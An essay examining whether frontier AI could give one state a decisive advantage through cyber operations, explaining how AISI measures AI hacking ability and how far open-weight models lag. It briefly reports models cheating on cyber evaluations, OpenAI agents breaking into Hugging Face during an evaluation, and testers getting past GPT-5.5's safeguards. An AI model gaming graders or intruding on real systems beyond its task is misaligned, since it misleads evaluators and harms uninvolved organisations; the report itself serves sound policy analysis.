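# Frontier AI in cyber operations as a test of decisive state advantage

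## What a decisive advantage in cyberspace would require

In a cyber operation, a government, criminal group or other party uses computer networks to spy on an opponent, steal from it or disrupt its machines. Difficult operations have always depended on a few highly skilled people. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, can now do some of their work. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), these models showed sophisticated cyber abilities throughout 2025 and improved markedly in early 2026.

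Some strategists expect the state with the best AI to gain a lead that its rivals cannot offset. Others expect AI to spread, as electricity and the internet did, and to benefit the states that use it well more than the state that had it first. Governments may act on one of these expectations before anyone has tested it. The usual goal of the AI race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race to AGI would pose serious security risks for the United States if belief in an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" drives it.

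### The term and its cyber version

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A state that could overpower every rival except one would not meet this definition. The advantage required also depends on what rivals can do. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The same entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a dominant power may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) tightens Bostrom's definition to require effective countermeasures against every possible move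 by the opponents. On that reading, a state would not have a decisive advantage if even one rival had a dependable means of retaliation. For states, a decisive advantage amounts to a lead large and lasting enough for one actor to impose its will on all rivals.

The cyber version of decisive advantage comes from RAND, which published a paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd in February 2025 on five problems that AGI would pose for national security. Mitre presented them to a US Senate subcommittee the following month. The first is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". As an example, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, describes a capability so good at finding and exploiting flaws in enemy defences that it allows "a splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike".

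In the Cold War, a "splendid first strike" meant a nuclear attack that destroyed the enemy's nuclear forces before it could use them. Mitre's cyber strike would remove only the victim's ability to retaliate through computers, leaving its missiles, submarines and aircraft. The consequences he lists are serious (a disturbed military balance in key regions, proliferation, a faster technological race), but they fall well short of world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes a stronger capability that believers in AI dominance expect, cyberwarfare that might disable an enemy's retaliatory capabilities altogether. A state that could do what Mitre describes would have a formidable weapon, but it would need the stronger capability, or help from other weapons, to have a decisive advantage in Bostrom's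 sense. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists whether cyber attacks alone could establish strategic control among its open questions.

### Two views of AI and national power

Amadori and colleagues call the first view the dominance doctrine. Its argument runs in steps. At some point AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, so that the supply of human researchers no longer limits the pace. From then on the leader's progress compounds, and any gap between it and the next state grows. The leader uses its AI to design weapons and run military operations, until it can neutralise its rivals' defences cheaply and at little risk. It can then stop every other AI programme by threat or by force, which makes the position permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the proponents whom the survey quotes, thinks it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive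 if progress becomes fast enough. (The survey also describes an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect equally fast progress but think that humans would lose control of the result. On that view no state wins.)

How large a lead the argument requires is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes AI progress as a series of capability levels. Proponents of racing seem to assume that at some level, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone below, including a rival just one level down. If the leader has to be several levels ahead, it must first build that lead, which may be hard, and then protect it from theft, when the major AI companies are unlikely to have good enough security soon. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) similarly concludes that a small lead is usually not enough for decisive power, and that a breakthrough is decisive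 only when one side alone has made it.

The diffusion view holds that AI is a general-purpose technology whose effects depend on how widely and how well people use it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes this case. It separates the invention of AI methods from the building of products, the decision to adopt them and their spread through society, and argues that each stage has its own speed limit. Its model case is electricity. Electric motors had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

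In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that the states that rose in past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, and that an early monopoly of a leading industry mattered less. Mitre makes a similar point under the second problem in his testimony, where he says that the ability to adopt a new technology has historically mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. A later paper, RAND (2026), separates the race to develop AGI from the races to gain military power from it and to adopt AI across the economy, since a state could win one of these races and lose another.

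Cyber operations are an awkward case for the diffusion view, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They grant that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, so their argument about electricity offers little reassurance here. They rely instead on the claims that states can match frontier capabilities within months, that freely available models are also only months behind, and that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Their precedent for the last claim is automated flaw-finders such as fuzzers, programs that bombard software with malformed input until something breaks. These tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, and although anyone could download them, they became core tools of defence. They also admit that earlier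 transitions were painful, with fifteen-year-olds bringing down large shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk this time.

Both camps expect AI to make attacks easier, but they disagree about whether one state can keep the benefit to itself for long enough to matter.

### Flaws, intrusions and models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. For example, an online shop has a vulnerability if customers can read a stranger's order by changing a digit in the web address of their own. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the maker does not yet know of it. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, such as a picture file that lets its sender switch on the microphone of any phone that opens it. Finding a vulnerability and building a reliable exploit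 for it are separate tasks, and many vulnerabilities never yield a useful exploit.

An exploit, in turn, is only one part of an intrusion, which usually passes through several stages. Suppose that the target is a hospital.

1. In reconnaissance, the attackers learn what they can from outside, such as the names of staff and the software that the hospital runs.
2. They gain initial access, perhaps through a false invoice that a clerk opens or an exploit against the hospital's remote-login system.
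3. They establish persistence by installing a program that survives a restart.
4. They escalate their privileges, for instance by finding an administrator's password on the clerk's machine.
5. They move laterally from that machine to others until they reach the server that holds the patient records.
6. They act on their objective, copying the records or locking them and demanding money.

Real attackers skip stages, repeat them or take them in a different order. At each stage they may trip an alarm, and an AI model that excels at one stage may still fail at the next.

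Who can use a model depends on how its developer releases it. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor users and cut them off. Developers can also restrict access from the start. When Anthropic, a US AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited the model to a few major technology companies because of its hacking ability, as IAPS reports. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download, modify and run the model, even offline, and the developer cannot control how they use it or withdraw their copies.

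A state-sponsored group is a hacking team that investigators attribute to a government or its contractors. It could be an ordinary-looking software firm whose employees break into foreign ministries for an intelligence service. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations, though this rests on the AI companies' own analyses. The first espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work became public in 2025.

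### Why cyberspace is an early test

In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) expects AI to affect the balance between attack and defence more directly in cyberspace than elsewhere because AI is itself software. A machine can often check immediately whether a hacking attempt worked, for example whether the program crashed or the intruder read the protected file. Developers can therefore train models on large numbers of such tasks, and outsiders can measure the progress. A state can also copy the tools for free, so if it has one working AI hacker, it can run a thousand, provided it has the computing power.

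An attacker also does not have to build a factory or a weapon system to use an exploit, so one of the stronger objections to a decisive advantage in other fields does not apply in cyberspace. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that AI will soon allow rapid manufacture of weapons, because progress in robotics has been slow. A missile shield or a drone fleet would have to wait for such manufacture.

The history of cyber operations gives a further reason to expect that, if the dominance view is correct anywhere in the near term, signs of it should appear in cyberspace. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026), a former US assistant secretary of defence for cyber policy, finds that a shortage of experts has done more than anything else to keep cyber operations from having strategic results. Sulmeyer expects AI to ease that shortage.

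The test has two weaknesses. The first is that realistic performance is hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the easier a task is to score automatically, the less it tends to resemble messy professional work. Finding a hidden file in a simulated network is very different from breaking into a guarded defence ministry. The second is that a negative result in cyberspace would not apply to every kind of military power. Free copying helps the leader to scale up, but it helps a thief or an imitator just as much. A lead might last longer where a rival needs shipyards or missile plants to catch up.

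### Five conditions

For AI to give one state a decisive advantage through cyberspace, five things must be true together.

The state needs models that can do things in cyber operations that no rival's models can do, by a wide margin and for a meaningful time. It also needs exclusive access to that capability. A country's companies can be ahead and still sell the same service to the rival's citizens or lose the model to thieves, and someone else may release a nearly equal model as a free download. On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Mythos and National Power*, Sulmeyer and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, discussed whether the war would change if Ukraine had Mythos and Russia did not. The example is relevant here because it assumes that Russia lacks the model.

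Conversion into access means using the ability to find flaws to establish a presence inside important systems, such as military communications, power control and government networks, many of which have no direct connection to the internet. The limits are partly human, because people have to choose targets, obtain authority and judge what an attack will do. Sulmeyer lists the obstacles as a lack of experts, the difficulty of predicting effects and the complexity of classification rules.

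Slow defence requires that the attacker uses the target's flaws before the target repairs them and evicts any intruders. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, think that defence will probably benefit more than attack in the end, above all in phones, browsers and large internet services, which their makers can update quickly. They are less hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems, and foresee perhaps a few years of constant attacks. The requirement may therefore be met for only part of a country's infrastructure. The leading state has old transformers too, so it is exposed to any attacks its rivals can still carry out.

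Finally, the attack must have a lasting political effect. The target has to give in or lose the ability to resist, and this must still hold after its engineers have restored its systems. Past cyber operations have rarely come close to achieving this.

The two views lead to different expectations about each condition:

| Condition | What one would observe if the dominance view is right | What one would observe if the diffusion view is right |
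|---|---|---|
| Capability lead | The gap between the leading state's models and the next state's holds for years or widens | Rivals reach the same level within months |
| Exclusivity | Rivals cannot build, buy, steal or download an equivalent | Open-weight models and rented access put similar ability in many hands |
| Conversion into access | The leader enters well-defended networks on a scale that human teams never managed | Test scores rise much faster than successful intrusions into defended networks |
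| Slow defence | Important flaws stay open, and intruders keep their access | Defenders find and fix flaws with the same tools, with old equipment lagging |
| Lasting political effect | A target state yields and does not recover its freedom of action | The target repairs the damage, answers by other means and carries on |

A decisive advantage requires all five conditions to hold, so the claim fails if any one of them fails. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). But the conditions are not independent. A superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might widen the lead, write the exploits and outpace the defenders all at once, so proponents of the dominance view do not see the need for all five conditions as a serious weakness. The conditions could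 also fail together, since the theft of one model could end both the lead and the exclusivity on the same day and give the defenders a better tool.

To gain a decisive advantage, the leading state must get into enough important systems before a rival has an equivalent model and before defenders close the flaws or remove the intruders. If its lead is twelve months and defenders need three, it has only three months, and extending the lead to two years would not give it more time. Assessing whether a lead is decisive therefore requires knowing how fast defenders move as well as how long the lead is.

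### Useful, large and decisive edges

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "advantage" for things of very different size. A useful edge lets a state do more of what intelligence services already do. It can read more of a rival's mail, at lower cost and with fewer staff, while the rival goes on functioning and spies in return. With a large but temporary edge, a state could, for some months, enter most of the networks a rival depends on and perhaps shut down its electricity or payments. The damage might be terrible, but the rival would still have its armed forces and could expect to recover once it had repaired its systems or obtained similar models. An edge is decisive only if no rival can retaliate effectively or catch up, and the leader can keep it that way.

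*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019), which treats AI systems as the actors, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from a "major" one, which is enough to threaten human society with catastrophe but does not give control over it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers the most useful division for states. Its lower tier is "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence remains intact. Its higher tier is a "strategic monopoly", which upsets the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to one state's will. Although the paper takes the prospect of AI superweapons very seriously, it places even an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a country's critical infrastructure in the lower tier. Its examples for the higher tier include sensors that reveal the position of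 nuclear submarines and a defence that stops every missile.

A state that expected its large edge in cyberspace to fade might make it decisive by crippling rival AI projects before they could catch up. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), surprise counts for more in cyber conflict and cyber weapons are likely to be first-strike weapons, which would add to the temptation. But states that are behind can use sabotage too. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it relatively easy to disrupt an AI project through covert cyberattacks or physical strikes on data centres, and they expect states that fear falling behind to threaten the leader with such attacks.

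## How AI's hacking ability is measured

The first of the five conditions is that one state's models are far ahead of another's, and judging this requires measuring hacking ability. Evaluators use three measures: short tasks graded by the skill a person would need, simulated networks called cyber ranges, and the cyber time horizon, which converts scores on tasks of different lengths into a single duration. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023.

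### Tasks graded by human skill

A narrow task tests one skill in a self-contained setting. The evaluators might give the model a small website with a flaw in its login page and ask for a secret string of text that only a successful intruder could read. The model runs commands, reads the output and tries again until it submits an answer or reaches a set limit. A script then checks the answer. Human hackers have long trained on such "capture-the-flag" exercises.

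AISI grades its tasks by the experience a human practitioner would need, from less than a year for an apprentice task to more than ten years for an expert one. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models completed apprentice tasks just over 10 per cent of the time in early 2024 and about half the time by 2025. The first model able to complete expert tasks appeared in 2025.

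Scores on expert tasks rose quickly after that. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite, against 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for the slightly older GPT-5.4. The full suite had 95 tasks at four difficulty levels, covering skills such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

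These pass rates make models easy to rank, but they are a poor measure of how long a model can work without help, which matters because an intrusion may take an expert days.

### From success rates to a time horizon

A model's cyber time horizon is the length of cyber task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The model itself may need much less time.

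AISI takes its method from METR, a research non-profit that measures horizons for software work. The evaluators first time experts on each task or estimate how long an expert would need. The model then attempts all the tasks, and the evaluators fit a curve to its success rates, which tend to fall as tasks get longer. METR uses a logistic curve, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent, and b sets how steeply success falls with length. Suppose that two invented models have these results:

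| Expert time for the task | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 11% |

For Model A, the fitted curve has h = 1 hour and b = 1, so its 50 per cent horizon is one hour. Setting P(t) to 0.8 gives t/h = 0.25, so its 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes. Model A's horizon therefore depends on how reliable it needs to be. Model B's curve has the same b but h = 2 hours, which makes its 80 per cent horizon 30 minutes. If Model B came out six months after Model A, the horizon doubled in six months. With a longer series of models, the evaluators fit an exponential curve to the horizons by date and calculate the doubling time from it.

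The method works only if the model fails often enough. If a model solved every task in the table, any sufficiently large h would fit the results, and the evaluators could say only that its horizon was longer than their longest task.

### How fast the horizon has grown

AISI's estimates of the doubling time have shortened. Its December report put the doubling time at roughly eight months, as an upper bound, with the 50 per cent horizon rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI posted in May 2026, dates the eight-month estimate to November 2025 and gives a newer one, from February 2026, of 4.7 months for the 80 per cent horizon. In a year, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold at the eight-month rate and about 5.9-fold at the 4.7-month rate. Part of the change may come from the choice of period, since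 the December report's series begins in early 2023 and the February estimate begins in late 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The doubling time also determines how far behind in ability a state is when its models lag the leader's by a given time. If the horizon doubles every eight months, a model that is a year behind has a horizon about a third as long as the leader's. If it doubles every 4.7 months, that model's horizon is about a sixth as long. Faster progress therefore means that the same lag produces a larger gap in ability, which supports the dominance view as long as the lag does not shrink.

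These figures are least reliable for the best models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could not determine at what task length its success rate would begin to fall. The task lengths are also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. However, the trend before Mythos does not depend on any single model. Leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate data on software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

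Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimated slightly slower progress using METR's method, 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Its estimate of the 50 per cent horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about three hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. The two organisations used different tasks and success rates, so the difference between 4.7 and 5.7 months means little, but both found that progress has sped up.

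### The effect of a larger budget

All of these horizons depend on how much work the evaluators let the model do, which they limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex two million tokens per task and found a horizon of 3.1 hours. With ten million, the horizon was 10.5 hours. On Lyptus's trend, models would take about ten months to improve by that much.

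AISI caps its horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and use tools). AISI admits that this understates what the models can do. It keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over time, and because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI later found that raising the cap also changes the apparent speed of progress.

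A government determined to enter a particular network would have no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. Lyptus's result suggests that a state with an older model could partly close the gap on a few important targets by using more tokens on each, although the leader could also use more. A lead in computing power may therefore matter as well as a lead in models, especially for a state that wants to attack many targets at once.

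A model can also score highly without using the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The automatic marker may still record a success when a model cheats, so evaluators also have to examine how the model reached its answer.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated network in which testers let an attacker, human or AI, try to reach a goal. It tests whether a model can combine many skills, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes. AISI's two earlier ranges are "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, and "Cooling Tower". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. The attacker starts with a foothold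 inside the network, and nobody defends it. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the cap in its horizon tests.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In AISI's first evaluation, it had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and had not completed Cooling Tower.

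With only ten attempts each, it is hard to tell which of the two models is better at The Last Ones. If both had a 45 per cent chance of success on each attempt, their scores would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The improvement between checkpoints matters more to anyone tracking a rival's progress, because it came without a new model release that outsiders could have noticed.

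Results on a long range can jump suddenly because a modest gain in reliability at each step compounds over the whole intrusion. If a model cannot retry failed steps and succeeds at each of the 32 steps 90 per cent of the time, it will finish only about 3 per cent of its attempts (0.9³²). At 98 per cent per step, it will finish about 52 per cent. Real models can retry, so the calculation is only illustrative.

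### Zero Energy and the NCSC's warning

In both ranges, a model had to follow a route that the designers had planted. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every run that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model of July 2026, failed every attempt.

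Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's Windows accounts and computers form three separate groups, for corporate work, management and research, each with its own administrators. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on individual computers monitors for malicious activity. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its architecture.

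The models started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. AISI told them to recover the password hash of the research group's chief administrator account and gave them no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an intruder can often log in with it directly. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

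GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no successes, but it does not prove that the model will always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

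A misconfigured router in the range made the task easier than AISI had intended. The designers meant the models to break into outward-facing machines first, but the models could pretend that their connections came from inside the network and so reach the protected services directly. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". The test therefore provides little evidence about the models' ability to gain initial access. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol should still hold, since the older model presumably faced the same faulty router and failed. Real networks also contain configuration mistakes that attackers exploit when they find them.

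In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published alongside the Zero Energy test results, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that AI progress changes the risk calculus for every organisation. The test is the new evidence for this warning. Help Net Security reports that Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could autonomously compromise some British company networks. That judgement goes further than the test result because it also draws on the NCSC's knowledge of the security practices it commonly sees. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He also cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any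 hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

Haigh's practical advice was mostly familiar. He told organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be on the internet, fix flaws within hours instead of days, monitor continuously and rehearse recovery. He also told them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### Defenders, alarms and hardened targets

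The biggest difference between the ranges and a real operation is that the ranges have no opponents. According to Digital Watch, AISI's ranges of early 2026 had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. A model could try a thousand passwords or scan every machine on the network without consequence. In a ministry with active defenders, the same behaviour might lead staff to disconnect the machine, reset the passwords and look for the intruder elsewhere.

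Zero Energy added automated protection on individual computers, but still had no security team and no human or AI response to an incident. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a security team most of a day to notice the attack. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Haigh thinks such attacks would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time, and many organisations have nobody monitoring their systems at night.

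Tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluated GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, suggest that stealth has not improved as fast as other skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100 per cent on short tasks in simulated network attacks and 100 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94 and 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 per cent on evasion, against 51 for the older model. Most spies need stealth, because an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access and reveal their methods. Stealth matters less to an attacker who needs only an hour to wipe a company's computers.

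Irregular also tested the model on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, where it sometimes found vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges that Irregular had labelled easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top grade, "elite". Since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the three lower grades, human predictions of difficulty seem to be an unreliable guide to how hard a challenge will be for a model.

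Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This need not conflict with AISI's description of Zero Energy as a hardened network, because "hardened" covers a wide range of protection. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Some of these differences would make a real company harder to attack than Zero Energy, while others, such as having old equipment, would make it easier.

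Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to work alone and build functioning exploits for unknown flaws, from minor to severe, in a wide range of well-protected critical systems that are in actual use. The second is to devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI places both Astra models at this level. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability, since the models had only a goal and found their own route. It is much weaker evidence that they could break into many critical systems, and a decisive advantage would require access to many at once.

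The tests can also understate what an attacker could do. AISI calls its results a minimum because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human expert steering the model could improve them. It also did not measure how much a model would help a skilled human team, which is how state hackers would probably work. But the minimum applies only to the test conditions, and a model that always succeeds in an unguarded network may do much worse in a guarded one.

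AISI also ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Customers get versions that are meant to refuse such work, though AISI's testers got around GPT-5.5's safeguards for every malicious cyber request they tried. The results are therefore closer to what a government could do with the developer's cooperation than to what a criminal could do with a subscription. For the next version, AISI plans to isolate parts of the network more strongly and run separate tests that start outside and inside it. The tests that start outside would measure more directly whether models can gain initial access.

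### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI says that Astra, the model that later solved Zero Energy, was not involved, so breaking into a working company's systems did not require it. The intrusion is stronger evidence than any cyber range result that hacking ability carries over to real networks. But one intrusion does not establish a success rate, and a company that exists to share files over the internet is more exposed than a military network with no outside connection.

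## How long a lead in models lasts

The first models to solve AISI's ranges all came from American companies. How much this helps the United States depends on how soon other countries have models that can do the same. Most public evidence compares closed models with open-weight ones. The strongest closed models are American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of the gap between the two countries, though a Chinese laboratory may have better models than it publishes.

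### Measuring a lag in months

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, evaluators give a new open-weight model and a series of older closed models the same tests. They find the earliest closed model that did about as well and count the time between the two release dates. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If it performs like a closed model released in February, the lag is four months.

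Evaluators with many tests can put every model on a single scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses one on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A new model's lag is how long ago the best closed model had the same score.

The result is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. The follower may need more or less time than that to reach today's frontier. The lag is also shortest on the day a new open-weight model comes out. If no better open-weight model had followed GLM-5.2 for three months, a lag of four months would have grown to seven.

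### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) was the institute's first public analysis of the question. It tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 70 narrow tasks that older models had also attempted. Eighteen of the tasks were for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

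GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both results held when AISI raised the token cap to 50 million and used its full set of tasks.

Open-weight models lagged further behind on the ranges. AISI ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step range. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model for cyber work even at release. The headline lag of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges and cannot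 tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The gap in months has therefore narrowed, although outsiders cannot check the earlier figure.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

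AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. A more serious limit is that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped ahead of the trend. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

CAISI reached the same estimate for GLM-5.2. It rated the model on par with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability but with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability, so its lag is about two months shorter in cyber than overall. An earlier CAISI evaluation (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability.

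### Kimi K3 and the 41 browser flaws

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested the model on exploit writing and on The Last Ones. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI sells models, but both belong to governments with an interest in the outcome of the AI race.

The exploit test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a known vulnerability and earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to an exploit. It must first crash the program, then read and write memory it should not be able to access, then take control of what the program does next, and finally run code of its own choosing. Attackers want this last stage, called arbitrary code execution,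 because it lets them take over the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but it did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20, or 49 per cent. With no successes in 41, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, which is far below that of the closed models.

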